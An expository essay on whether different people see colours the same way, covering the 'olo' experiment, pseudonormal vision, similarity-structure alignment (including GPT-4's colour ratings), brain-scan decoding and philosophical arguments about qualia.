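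The patients could compare their two eyes and tell that something had changed, but they had no earlier experience of red, so they could not tell whether what they now saw was what other people call red. The woman with one colour-blind eye could name the colours she saw with it only because she had already seen the full range with her other eye.

### Olo

In 2025 Fong, Doyle and colleagues showed people with normal vision a colour that nobody had seen before (*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*). Every natural light that excites M cones also excites L or S cones, because the wavelengths they respond to overlap. The researchers avoided this by using a laser to stimulate individual cones. They first mapped one to two thousand cones in a small area of each person's retina and identified their types. Then they tracked the eye's movements and delivered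 about 100,000 tiny doses of light a second, aimed only at the M cones. They called the resulting colour "olo", after the ideal L, M and S cone responses of 0, 1 and 0.

Five people compared olo with other lights, which appeared in the same small square a second or so later. None of them could match it even with a nearly pure laser light, which gives the most vivid natural blue-green. They first had to dilute olo with white:

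olo + white = laser light of 501 to 512 nanometres.

Subtracting the white from both sides puts olo beyond the laser light, outside the range of natural colours. The five people described olo as teal, green or blue-green, and all rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the laser light.

The researchers sometimes aimed each dose two cones away from its target without telling anyone, and people then saw roughly the laser's ordinary colour instead of olo. In another test, people were asked which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, and they could only guess when the doses missed their targets. These checks matter because three of the five participants were co-authors who knew the purpose of the study. However, nobody has seen pure olo, since the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the absorbed light went to neighbouring cones.

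According to Kornaraki (2026), in *Το χρώμα που έχουν δει μόλις επτά άνθρωποι*, only seven people had seen olo by August 2026. Each of them could compare it with more familiar colours, so the claim that it looks more vivid than any natural blue-green needs no comparison between minds, unlike the claim that it looks the same to all of them.

Those of us who haven't seen olo may be able to imagine it. In *What Would It Mean to See a New Color?*, Fitzgerald (2026) recommends an article in which Rivka Galchen recalls David Hume's conclusion that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could picture the missing shade. Olo is harder to imagine than a missing blue because it lies outside the range of colours we know.

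The experiment also shows that the same light can look a different colour depending on which cones respond. A laser that normally looks green looked red or orange to people when it struck L cones, and blue-green or green when it struck M cones. If someone's L and M cones had each other's pigments, red things might look green to them.

### Could two pigments change places?

Piantanida proposed such an exchange in 1974. He worked with a theory that colour-blind men have the usual cones, but some of the cones contain the wrong pigment. In one type, the L cones contain M pigment, and in another, the M cones contain L pigment. A man who inherited both conditions would have M pigment in his L cones and L pigment in his M cones. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, who discussed the idea in 1996, called such people "pseudonormal" and cited an estimate that they make up 14 in every 10,000 men.

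A pseudonormal man would pass the tests that revealed Dalton's colour blindness. Exchanging the L and M pigments leaves him with the same three equations as everyone else, so the same lights match for him. On the anomaloscope he would choose the usual mixture of red and green. Most people have more L cones than M cones, so he would probably have more M pigment than L pigment, and red lights might look slightly dim to him. But the proportions vary so much among ordinary people that this would not identify him.

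The conclusion that a pseudonormal man's colours are inverted depends on the bridge principle that a quale depends on which cells respond, whatever pigment they contain. Olo supports this principle in adults whose brains developed with the usual pigments. A pseudonormal man's brain would have developed with the exchanged pigments and might have adapted to them in childhood. Grush and Knoepfler's colour-rotating goggles could not settle whether such adaptation occurs, since both men wore them as adults. Nida-Rümelin argued that no philosophical theory should rule out in advance a hypothesis that vision scientists take seriously. If she is right, the hypothesis of pseudonormal vision counts against verificationism even if no pseudonormal man exists.

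Such men now seem unlikely to exist, partly because nobody has found any difference between L and M cones besides their pigments. Piantanida's hypothesis requires one, since otherwise a pigment could not end up in the wrong kind of cone. In 1986 Jeremy Nathans and colleagues showed that the genes for the two pigments are nearly identical and lie next to each other on the X chromosome. Each developing cone switches on one of them, apparently more or less at random. *Color Blind?* (Irving, 2026) reports a Japanese study which found that only three amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, separate red from green vision.

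If a cone is an L cone only because it contains L pigment, the pigments cannot be in the wrong cones, and Piantanida's man would have normal colour vision. His brain would have to learn from the cones' signals which cones were which. This seems possible, because the treated monkeys' new pigment went into existing cones and their adult brains could still use the difference in signals. Researchers do not fully understand how the brain does this, so the evidence does not exclude every other way in which red and green might be exchanged.

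Dalton discovered his colour blindness because a leaf and some wax matched in colour for him but not for his friends. A woman with four-dimensional colour vision could tell apart lights that match for other people, and Hurvich's subjects picked different lights as pure green. A pseudonormal man, whose cone pigments are exchanged, would make the same matches and distinctions as people with normal vision. If he had learned to call his experience of grass "unmixed green", he would also pick the usual light as pure green. Piantanida therefore had to infer from genetics that such men exist, and nobody has identified one by testing his colour vision.

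## Can similarity judgements match one person's colours to another's?

A pseudonormal man would pass every test that depends on which lights look the same. Researchers can also ask people how different two colours look, for every pair in a large set. The answers form a pattern, in which turquoise might be close to green and far from orange. If tomatoes gave Invert a quale that Nonvert gets from something else, tomatoes might have a different place in Invert's pattern than in Nonvert's.

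Naotsugu Tsuchiya, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Australia, and Masafumi Oizumi of the University of Tokyo use the term "qualia structure", with "qualia" in the neutral sense, for the pattern of similarities and differences among a person's experiences. They estimate this structure from the person's similarity judgements. With several colleagues, they have developed a way to compare two people's structures without assuming that a red disc gives both people the same experience.

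People find it easier to compare two colours than to describe one. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that someone rating how similar two colours are needs little memory or imagination and never has to put the experience into words.

### Why a correlation assumes the answer

Suppose Ann and Bea look at three coloured discs and rate how different each pair looks, where a higher number means a bigger difference.

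| Pair of discs | Ann's rating | Bea's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Red and purple | 2 | 3 |
| Red and yellow | 3 | 2 |
| Purple and yellow | 4 | 4 |

Researchers usually compare such ratings by calculating their correlation, which is 1 if the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no tendency to do so. Here the correlation is 0.5, so we might conclude that Ann's and Bea's colour experiences are moderately alike.

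But the calculation pairs Ann's rating of red and purple with Bea's rating of the same two discs, so it assumes that the purple disc has the same place in both women's experience. Suppose that purple things give Bea the quale Ann gets from yellow things, and vice versa. Bea then has the same three qualia as Ann, with the same distances between them, but a correlation of 0.5 shows neither that the structures match perfectly nor that two of the qualia are swapped.

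In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier comparisons and argue that researchers should consider every possible match, because any of my colours might correspond to any of yours, or to something between two of yours.

### Matching without labels

To do this, researchers remove the labels and compare only the distances, a method known as unsupervised alignment. We can call Bea's three experiences P, Q and R, ignoring for now which disc produced which. P and Q are 2 apart, P and R are 3 apart, and Q and R are 4 apart. There are six ways to pair these with Ann's experiences of red, purple and yellow. For each, we can subtract Bea's distances from Ann's, square the differences and add up the squares.

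| Ann's red | Ann's purple | Ann's yellow | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R | 0 |
| P | R | Q | 2 |
| Q | P | R | 2 |
| Q | R | P | 6 |
| R | P | Q | 6 |
| R | Q | P | 8 |

Only the first row fits perfectly. We can now look at the labels, which show that Bea had P when she saw the red disc, Q for the yellow one and R for the purple one. The alignment therefore matches Ann's purple with Bea's yellow, which reveals the swap.

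It can do so only because the three distances differ. If red were 3 from both purple and yellow, and those two were 4 apart, exchanging purple and yellow would leave every distance unchanged, so there would be two perfect matches, each the mirror image of the other. If all three colours were 3 apart, all six possible matches would be perfect, and the ratings couldn't be used to choose between them. Even if two distances differed slightly, as with 3, 3.1 and 4, the mirror match would have a total mismatch of only 0.02, which small errors in people's ratings could easily hide. The irregular arrangement of human colours makes a swap hard to conceal, and it also makes a unique match possible.

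Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, for which the number of one-to-one matches has 145 digits, so no computer could try them all. They searched for a good match with a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Mathematicians explain optimal transport with piles of sand that someone has to move from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. In this version, the cost depends on how badly the move distorts the distances between places. The method looks for the table of numbers Γ that minimises

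Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where Σ means adding up over all values of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. The symbols have these meanings:

- *i* and *j* stand for any two colours in the first structure, and *k* and *l* for any two in the second.
- *D*ᵢⱼ is how different *i* and *j* look in the first structure.
- *D*′ₖₗ is how different *k* and *l* look in the second.
- Γᵢₖ is the amount of sand that goes from colour *i* to colour *k*. It is never negative, and with *n* colours, each row and each column of Γ adds up to 1/*n*.

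A term in the sum is large if much of *i* goes to *k* and much of *j* goes to *l*, but the distance between *i* and *j* differs from the distance between *k* and *l*. If all of colour *i* goes to colour *k*, then Γᵢₖ is 1/*n*. If colour *i* is divided among several colours, *n* times Γᵢₖ can serve as the probability that *i* corresponds to *k*.

For Ann and Bea, *n* is 3, so each one-to-one match puts ⅓ in three cells of the table and 0 in the rest. The sum counts every pair of colours twice, once in each order. It is therefore 2 × 2 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 4/9 for the match in the second row of the table above, and 0 for the match in the first row.

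No formula gives the best Γ directly, and a search can get stuck on a mediocre match that no small change would improve. The researchers therefore ran the search 200 times from random starting points. To help the search, they subtracted εH(Γ) from the cost, where the entropy H(Γ) measures how evenly the sand is spread and ε sets its weight. They kept the result with the lowest cost, calculated without this term. They used the colour labels only afterwards, to see how many colours the search had matched with themselves.

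### Ninety-three colours

The participants were English speakers who did the experiment online, on their own screens. They saw two coloured discs on a grey background for a quarter of a second and rated how different the discs looked. People with typical colour vision used a scale from 0 to 7. Colour-blind people used an equivalent eight-step scale, from −4 to 4 with no zero.

Everybody rated each of their pairs twice. The researchers excluded people whose two sets of answers disagreed too much and people who missed instructions to click on a particular number. They also showed the colour-blind volunteers numbers hidden in patterns of dots, and excluded those who could read numbers that red–green colour-blind people usually can't or failed to read numbers that colour-blind people can. This left 426 people with typical vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had some form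 of red–green deficiency.

The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. Kawakita and colleagues therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time, taking 75 ratings from each. They represented the colours as points in a space of up to 20 dimensions, placed so that the distances between points fitted the ratings as closely as possible. They then aligned the points of two groups with no members in common, and repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups.

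The table gives the average results. A colour counts as "ranked first" if the alignment gave its own counterpart the highest probability of all 93 colours.

| Groups compared | Counterpart ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
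| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Within each kind of colour vision, the distances alone were enough to recover roughly which colour was which. About half the colours in the typical groups were matched to the wrong colour, but the right one was nearly always among the top candidates. These errors probably come mostly from noise in the ratings, since the researchers had split one population at random and had no reason to expect the halves to differ.

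Typical and colour-blind groups failed to match, but each group aligned well with others of its own kind using the same number of ratings, so noise cannot explain the failure. The two populations did slightly different versions of the task, which might have contributed. The researchers found a more obvious cause in the colour-blind groups' structures, where reds and greens lay close together.

Two sets of colour distances can correlate well and still align poorly. In one pair of groups, typical and colour-blind distances had a correlation of 0.66, which most psychologists would call substantial, yet the alignment matched only 1.1% of colours correctly. Kawakita and colleagues also simulated pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7, and found that some aligned almost perfectly while others did no better than chance.

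A failed alignment shows at most that two structures differ somewhere, so this failure does not show that every colour looks different to colour-blind people. Apparently, a difference that mainly concerned reds and greens was enough to misalign all the colours, including blues and yellows. The woman with one colour-blind eye found ordinary blues and yellows that matched what she saw with it, but an attempt to align the colours seen by her two eyes might well have failed for the same reason.

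### What averages hide

Pooling ratings also limits what the successful alignments can show. If one man in a group of 128 saw red and green swapped, he would have supplied less than 1% of the group's ratings and hardly changed its structure.

Even if inverted people were common, the typical groups could still align with each other. Suppose a third of the population had inverted colours and rated the discs accordingly. Each random group would then be about one-third inverted, so the groups' structures would match because each blended the two patterns in the same proportions. The alignment of typical groups therefore shows that the average is stable, but not that the people in each group are alike.

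In a University of Tokyo press release, Oizumi acknowledges that the researchers "could not say anything about individual differences" and would need to align individuals to do so. They estimate that this would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person. At the pace of the online experiment, each person would spend roughly eight hours rating discs.

In lecture slides from October, Tsuchiya (2025) lists work on individuals by Togashi and colleagues among his group's ongoing and future projects. Hendren and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Togashi and colleagues as an example of research with colour similarity ratings. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, quotes New Scientist coverage that called a study by Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues "the strongest evidence yet" that people have the same colour experiences.

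A match between two individuals would be better evidence than a match between two groups. We could then say that tomatoes have the same place in Ann's similarity structure as in Bea's, and ask whether both women therefore have the same quale when they see one.

### Palmer's limit

Even with such a match, what we can learn about experience from behavioural methods is limited, as Stephen Palmer argued, to its structure up to isomorphism. Two structures are isomorphic if their elements can be paired one to one in a way that preserves every relation. The distances 2, 3 and 4 fit Ann's experiences of red, purple and yellow, but they would also fit three smells or three villages on a map. If Bea had three qualia that Ann had never had, with the same distances between them, her ratings would be the same as Ann's.

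A match is therefore good evidence against the hypothesis that other people have my qualia in a different order, as long as reordering them would change the distances. But they could still have different qualia in the same pattern, because that hypothesis predicts the match just as well.

Kawakita and colleagues similarly describe a match between two people's structures as necessary but not sufficient for them to have the same experiences. They also suggest that people whose structures do not match exactly must have different experiences.

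This last claim is less secure than it looks, because ratings depend on how people judge as well as on what they experience. Suppose a pink disc and a red disc give Ann and Bea the same two qualia. Ann rates the discs as similar because both are reddish, while Bea rates them as different because one is much lighter. Their estimated structures will differ even though their experiences are the same. The same difficulty arose with Chase and Sanborn's coffee, since a man's liking for it could change because the taste had changed or because his standards had. Kawakita and colleagues themselves call a measured structure only an approximation, so two measurements might differ because people judge differently.

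The approach relies on the bridge principle that experiences with the same place in two matching structures have the same quale. Researchers could test part of this principle on one person. While Justin Knoepfler wore the colour-rotating goggles, red things looked blue to him, and he could say so because he remembered how they used to look. If someone rated the discs before putting on such goggles and again while wearing them, aligning the two sets of ratings should match red discs seen through the goggles with blue discs seen without them. That result would show that a quale can keep its place in the structure when different objects cause it. The experiment could not show whether the principle holds for someone with qualia that the wearer has never had, the possibility that Palmer's limit leaves open.

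### Ratings from a program that sees no discs

Two people's similarity judgements could also match because they share colour concepts, even if their experiences differ. English speakers know that orange lies between red and yellow, and could say so without seeing the colours. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that similarity ratings may partly reflect such concepts.

The same research group had already shown how much learned knowledge can achieve. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues collected similarity ratings of the same 93 colours from two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received each colour as a hex code, which specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit, rather than as a disc, and rated each pair from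 0 to 7. The researchers averaged the ratings from five runs and aligned them with the average ratings of all 426 people with typical vision.

They also tried two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, while LAB is meant to make the distance between two colours match how different they look.

| Compared with typical viewers | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
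|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 cannot have been measuring distances in RGB or LAB, because it would then have done as badly as those measures did. It must have used something it learned from its training data, which included a vast amount of human writing. A version of GPT-4 shown coloured patches as images also aligned well with people, though slightly less well than the version given colour codes.

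The 51% for human groups was a much noisier measurement than the 91.4% for GPT-4. The 51% came from pools of 128 people, with many pairs rated only once or twice, while the 91.4% came from comparing averages over everyone with a complete set of machine ratings. The gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-4's structure was more like a typical viewer's than typical viewers' structures are like each other's.

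Kawakita and colleagues do not think the result shows that language models are conscious. They use it to illustrate why a match does not guarantee the same experience, and Allen makes the same point. If GPT-4 can match typical viewers without having any qualia, two people could match partly because they have learned the same things about colour. The researchers think a shared language background may have contributed to GPT-4's match, since its training data was probably mostly English and the human participants were English speakers.

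However, learned concepts cannot explain all the human results. Colour-blind English speakers learn the same colour words as everyone else, so their ratings should have aligned with those of people with typical vision if the ratings had reflected only knowledge of those words. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had separated the effects of word knowledge and vision in 1992. Red–green colour-blind people arranged colours much as people with typical vision do when they compared them by name alone, but placed reds and greens close together when they saw the colours themselves.

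This shows that ratings depend on which colours people can tell apart, but not that people who can tell the same colours apart rely on their qualia when they rate how similar those colours are. A person with typical vision might recognise one disc as orange and another as pink, then rate the pair partly by what she knows about orange and pink. The quarter-second display makes elaborate reasoning unlikely, but recognising a colour takes very little time.

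### Children's colours

Young children provide a better check, because they have had less time to learn what adults say about colours. Children learn colour words slowly. Saji and colleagues argued in 2020 that a child also has to understand "red", "pink" and "purple" to master "orange".

Yusuke Moriguchi, a psychologist at Kyoto University, worked with Tsuchiya and others on a similarity task simple enough for three-year-olds. The children compared pairs of colours on a touch panel and chose one of four levels of similarity for each pair. The nine colours used make 36 pairs. The researchers tested children aged 3 to 12 in Japan and 6 to 8 in China, and compared both groups with Japanese adults.

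The structures were similar from early childhood onwards, which suggests that people don't need an adult's command of colour words to find orange closer to red than to blue. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), this consistency surprised the researchers, who want to repeat the study with more colours and in more cultures.

Three-year-olds know some colour words, though. Only about half of those tested completed the task, so the youngest children in the results may have been unusually advanced. Testing only nine colours could also miss finer differences. Two people might agree about all 36 pairs and still choose different hues as unique green, as adults with normal vision often do.

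If children's structures really are similar to adults', people probably do not learn them mainly from conversation. The similarity might come from the cones and the brain, which develop in similar ways in most people. This would still be only a similarity of pattern, so Palmer's limit applies to children too.

### Is anything left over?

Palmer's limit matters only if two people's qualia can differ while all their relations stay the same. Structuralists about qualia deny this, because they hold that what an experience of red is like depends entirely on its relations to other experiences. If they are right, two people whose relations matched completely would have the same experiences.

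Tsuchiya supports this view with a theorem from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. The theorem is the Yoneda lemma, and he summarises its lesson as "If the relations are the same, the two are the same." For distances between colours, there is a short proof of a similar result. Suppose colours *a* and *b* are equally far from every colour *x*:

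*d*(*a*, *x*) = *d*(*b*, *x*) for every *x*.

The colour *x* can be *a* itself, which is at distance 0 from *a*. So *b* is also at distance 0 from *a*, which means the two colours look exactly alike.

The proof is sound, but it concerns two colours in one space. It uses the distance between *a* and *b*, which nobody has measured when *a* is my red and *b* is yours. We would have to know how similar the two reds are before we could use the theorem to show that they are the same.

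The proof also depends on knowing which colour is which. In the earlier example of three colours that are all 3 apart, red is 0 from red and 3 from purple, while purple is 3 from red and 0 from purple. Their lists of distances differ, so the theorem correctly treats them as different colours. But if we remove the names, all six ways of matching these colours to another person's three preserve every distance. The theorem can distinguish colours within one labelled structure, but to compare two people we need to match two structures without assuming that their labels correspond.

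Structuralism therefore has to rest on philosophical argument. Its defenders can point out that when we try to say what red is like, we soon mention its relations to other colours, such as being close to orange and quite unlike green. They can also add more relations. Kawakita and colleagues suggest asking people to compare colours with musical tones and other experiences, since an experience with more known relations has fewer possible counterparts. This would rule out some odd cases. If green paper gave someone an experience like one of his own musical tones, as Schlick imagined, he would probably notice the resemblance. The difference could stay hidden only if his tones, and perhaps his tastes and smells, had been exchanged for something else too.

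Adding relations makes a hidden difference harder to describe, but it doesn't rule one out. Schlick could appeal to the verification principle to do that. A structuralist who rejects the principle needs another reason for saying that the pattern of relations is all there is to colour experience.

Hendren and colleagues, who defend a theory on which each experience has an internal structure of its own, think that comparisons between experiences cannot give a complete account of any of them. They would use similarity ratings to learn about experiences such as colours, which people cannot easily break down by introspection, but they agree that matching relations are necessary for sameness but not sufficient. A natural argument for their view is that orange seems to resemble red because of how the two colours look. If the looks explain the resemblance, different looks might explain the same resemblance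 in someone else. Structuralists have to say the reverse, that red looks as it does because of what it resembles.

GPT-4 raises a further difficulty for structuralists. Its ratings have nearly the right pattern, so if a pattern of similarities were enough for an experience of red, GPT-4 should have one, and so should a printed table of its answers. A structuralist can reply that, among beings that have experiences, the pattern determines which ones they have, while some other fact determines whether a being has any. This reply is reasonable, since whether other people have experiences is also a separate question from which ones they have. But a structuralist who gives it concedes that there is more to an experience than its place in a pattern, and critics will ask why the rest must be the same in everyone.

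Symmetrical colours cause a different problem. Shoemaker's creature that sees only greys can tell black from white, even though the two have exactly corresponding relations to the other shades. A structuralist can say that black and white differ from each other and that nothing more can be said about either. It would then make no sense to ask whether one such creature's black was another's black or white. Stalnaker held this sort of view about everyone's qualia. Structuralists would hold it only about creatures with symmetrical experiences, and the question whether your red is my red would have an answer only because human colours happen to be asymmetrical.

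Allen's main criticism is that one difference in a structure changes relations throughout it, so if I see red differently from you, I must also see every other colour differently. He adds that this could be so even if our structures remained the same. A structuralist will reject this second claim, which is Palmer's possibility again. The first is harder to avoid, because structuralists define every colour partly by its relation to red.

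Taken strictly, structuralism then implies that colour-blind people share none of their colours with anyone else, since all their colours have an unusual relation to red or green. It also seems to imply that tomatoes began to look different to the five people in the olo experiment when they first saw olo, because their red then had a relation to a new colour. Structuralists can avoid the second result by counting the colours people could see as well as those they have seen. They can soften the first by treating sameness of experience as a matter of degree. If only one of 93 colours moves, each of the others keeps 91 of its 92 distances to the rest, so it might look almost the same as before. On this version, two people with slightly different cones would have slightly different experiences of every colour, including the ones they agree about.

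## Could brain scans or linked brains settle the question?

Similarity ratings show how a person's experiences relate to one another, so two people with different qualia in the same pattern would give the same ratings. A brain scan doesn't depend on what people say about colours. If a tomato put Ann's and Bea's brains in very different states, we might suspect that it looked different to them, and if it put both brains in the same state, we might conclude that it looked the same. Either inference needs a bridge principle that links brain states to qualia. Some scientists and philosophers have imagined avoiding this inference by connecting two brains, so that one person sees what the other sees.

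### Predicting colours from other people's brains

Researchers could already tell from a brain scan which colour someone was looking at, but only after recording how that person's brain responded to each colour. Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, identified the colours people were looking at with a program trained without those people's responses to colour.

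Fifteen adults with normal colour vision lay in a scanner and watched expanding red, green or yellow rings, each colour at two levels of brightness. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing many thousands of nerve cells. According to Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?*, the rings occasionally flickered, and the volunteers pressed a button when they noticed, which kept them attentive.

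Brains differ in shape, so a voxel in one brain has no obvious counterpart in another. *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan, 2025) explains how the researchers matched brains without using colour. Everyone watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across their field of view, and their scans showed which voxels responded to which parts of it.

To see why this helps, suppose Ann and Bea each have two voxels. We know how Ann's voxels respond to red and yellow rings, and we want to know which ring Bea is looking at.

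| Part of the view | Ann, red ring | Ann, yellow ring | Bea, unknown ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2 (voxel 1) | 5 (voxel 1) | 2 (voxel 2) |
| Edge | 5 (voxel 2) | 2 (voxel 2) | 5 (voxel 1) |

Bea's first voxel gives 5 and her second gives 2. The checkerboard has shown that Bea's first voxel covers the edge of her view, while Ann's first covers the centre. When we compare edge with edge and centre with centre, Bea's responses match Ann's responses to red. If we had matched the voxels by number instead, we would have guessed that Bea was looking at yellow, because Ann's first and second voxels give 5 and 2 for yellow.

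Real brains have far more voxels, so the researchers used a method called shared response modelling. In its standard form, a program minimises

Σ ‖**X**ᵢ − **W**ᵢ**S**‖²,

where the sum runs over all the people *i*. The table **X**ᵢ lists how each of person *i*'s voxels responded at each moment of the checkerboard film, and **S** is a smaller table of responses common to everyone. **W**ᵢ is a recipe for turning the common responses into those of person *i*'s voxels. Once the program has found the recipe from the black-and-white film, researchers can run it backwards to translate person *i*'s colour scans into the common form.

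Bannert and Bartels then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on the colour scans of everyone except one person. They used it to identify the colours the remaining person was seeing. The classifier did significantly better than the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among three colours. It could also distinguish bright rings from dim ones.

The method worked because the brain's responses to colour vary with position in the visual field. In one visual area, voxels for the centre of the view were biased towards yellow and voxels for the edge towards red. Other areas had different patterns, but each area's pattern was similar from person to person. According to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025), the researchers suspect that some unknown functional or evolutionary pressure produced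 this uniformity.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

Sanders reports in *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* that Bartels had thought each brain's pattern for red might be as individual as a snowflake, or that the patterns might be much alike. Individual patterns would have been a serious problem for anyone who infers that people have similar experiences because they have similar brains.

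The experiment covered only a small part of colour vision. It left out blue, which the visual system processes differently, and all the participants had normal colour vision. Each voxel averages over so many cells that two people's wiring could differ in detail without their scans looking different. The "above chance" success describes the group, so one or two participants could have had unusual patterns.

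Bannert and Bartels set out to learn whether the same colour produces similar patterns in different brains, which Bannert called a slightly easier question than whether people's colours look alike. In a press statement reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Your Red Is My Red*, he said that they "can't say that one person's red looks the same" as another's. He told Dolan that people's experiences could still differ drastically even if their brain responses share similarities.

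The classifier needed only some regular difference between the three colours, possibly one unrelated to how they look. Someone who knew an orchestra's seating plan could tell whether the violins or the trumpets were playing by feeling which part of the stage was vibrating, even if they had never heard either instrument.

Scans could nevertheless reveal some kinds of inversion. Suppose Invert's nerve pathways cross early, so that a tomato sends his visual cortex the signals that grass sends everyone else's. The classifier would then label the tomato green, and researchers would know that his brain was unusual. But suppose his cortex responds to tomatoes just as other people's does, and the same activity gives him a different quale. The classifier would label the tomato correctly, and nobody would notice anything. To rule out this second case, we need a principle like the following:

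If two people's brains are in the same state, in the respects that matter, their experiences have the same character.

To use it, we need a reason to believe it and some idea of which respects matter.

### The case for trusting similar brains

The American philosopher Christopher Hill argued in *Sensations* (1991) that each kind of sensation is a kind of brain process. Whenever a person has a certain sensation, a certain process seems to be going on in the brain. Dualists, who think the two are distinct, need an extra law of nature to connect them. Hill thought identity was the best explanation of the correlation because it needs no such law.

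David Papineau, a British philosopher, relies more on causes. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experiences have physical effects. For example, seeing a red light makes a driver press the brake.
2. Every physical effect has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
3. The driver's foot does not have two independent causes, each of which would have been enough to move it.
4. So the experience of red is part of the physical cause.

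Scientists took longest to accept the second step. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, writes that earlier scientists were generally open to the idea of special mental forces that could move matter. Most scientists ruled out such forces in the brain only in the mid-twentieth century, once they understood in detail how nerve cells work.

If either argument succeeds, the quale of red is some physical state, P. Anyone in P then has that quale, just as anyone with a glass of H₂O has a glass of water. We need no further principle to extend the conclusion from one person to another.

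This would give us something to say against Byrne's sceptical argument, whose second premise was that nothing besides behaviour favours "others have my red" over "others have my green". Suppose a tomato puts me in state P and grass puts me in a different state, Q. If other people had my green when they looked at tomatoes, their brains should then be in state Q. So

Pr(tomatoes produce P in others | others have my red) > Pr(tomatoes produce P in others | others have my green).

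Evidence that tomatoes affect people's brains in similar ways therefore favours the view that their experiences of tomatoes are similar. People's similar genes and eyes already gave us some evidence of this kind, and Bannert and Bartels have added to it. But their scans support this view only if they measure P, or something that reliably goes with it. We can't work out from Hill's argument or Papineau's which of the brain's many physical states P is.

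### The explanatory gap

The American philosopher Joseph Levine argued in *Materialism and Qualia* that physical accounts leave something about experience unexplained. He contrasted "heat is the motion of molecules" with "pain is the firing of C-fibres". (C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers use them to stand for whatever physical state pain turns out to be.) The motion of molecules explains why heat melts ice and makes gases expand, and nothing about heat seems to be left unexplained. C-fibre firing may explain why injury makes people cry out, but not why the firing feels like pain instead of like something else, or like nothing. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

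His point was about what we can understand, and he did not conclude that pain is something other than a physical state. But the point has a practical consequence for comparing people. Because we understand why molecular motion is heat, we know that it makes no difference whether the molecules are in a kettle or a star. We don't understand why P feels like red, so we can't work out how far a brain state can differ from mine and still feel like red. Perhaps the same type of cell has to fire. Perhaps all that matters is the pattern of firing, or some chemical that nobody has thought to measure.

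Papineau replies that an identity needs no explanation. Someone who hears that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask for evidence, but it would be odd to ask why Twain was Clemens. Papineau thinks experience seems different from brain activity because of how we think about it. When we imagine red, we have something a little like the experience itself, but when we think about nerve cells, we don't, so the description of the cells seems to leave the experience out. This may explain why the gap feels so wide, but it doesn't show which brain differences to ignore when we compare two people.

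### Block's harder problem

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, argues that we may not even know what evidence would settle such a question. His main example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Block asks whether Data would be conscious if he perceived, believed and wanted things much as a human does, as far as ordinary psychology can describe, but had silicon chips instead of a brain.

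Data's mental states affect one another as ours do, but he doesn't share our biology. In human beings this organisation and this biology always occur together, so we can't learn which of them consciousness depends on by studying more human brains. Block thought that anyone who regards consciousness as real and as more than a function has no conception of what would count as a good reason for deciding whether Data is conscious. People who define consciousness by its function can avoid the problem, because on their view Data is plainly conscious.

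Block contrasts this harder problem with the "hard problem" of explaining how nerve tissue produces any experience at all. Someone with no conception of other people could still puzzle over the hard problem, but the harder problem is closely tied to the problem of other minds.

Other people, unlike Data, share both our biology and the way our minds work, so we can conclude that they have experiences without deciding which of these matters. But we face a smaller version of the problem when we ask whether their experiences are the same as ours. My brain and yours share a general plan but differ in countless details. If a tomato affects our brains in the same way at the scale of a voxel but not at the scale of a cell, we have to know which scale matters. Anyone who accepts Shoemaker's compromise and looks for the kind of brain state that plays each role has to answer the same question.

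### Finding the cells that matter

In 1983, Davida Teller and Edward Pugh suggested that most visual scientists probably believed in a particular set of nerve cells whose activity "form[s] the immediate substrate of visual perception". They called this set the bridge locus, an idea Movshon (2013) discusses in *Three comments on Teller’s “bridge locus”*. The cones are not part of the bridge locus because they are only the start of the chain that leads to it.

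Researchers can narrow down which brain activity might produce an experience by studying one person at a time. In 2008 Dona Murphey and colleagues tested a patient who had an electrode in a part of the brain that responds to colour. The tissue under the electrode responded most strongly to a bluish purple. When the researchers passed a small current through the electrode, the patient saw the same colour. This suggests that the cells there help produce the experience, though the current may have worked by affecting other cells further along the pathway.

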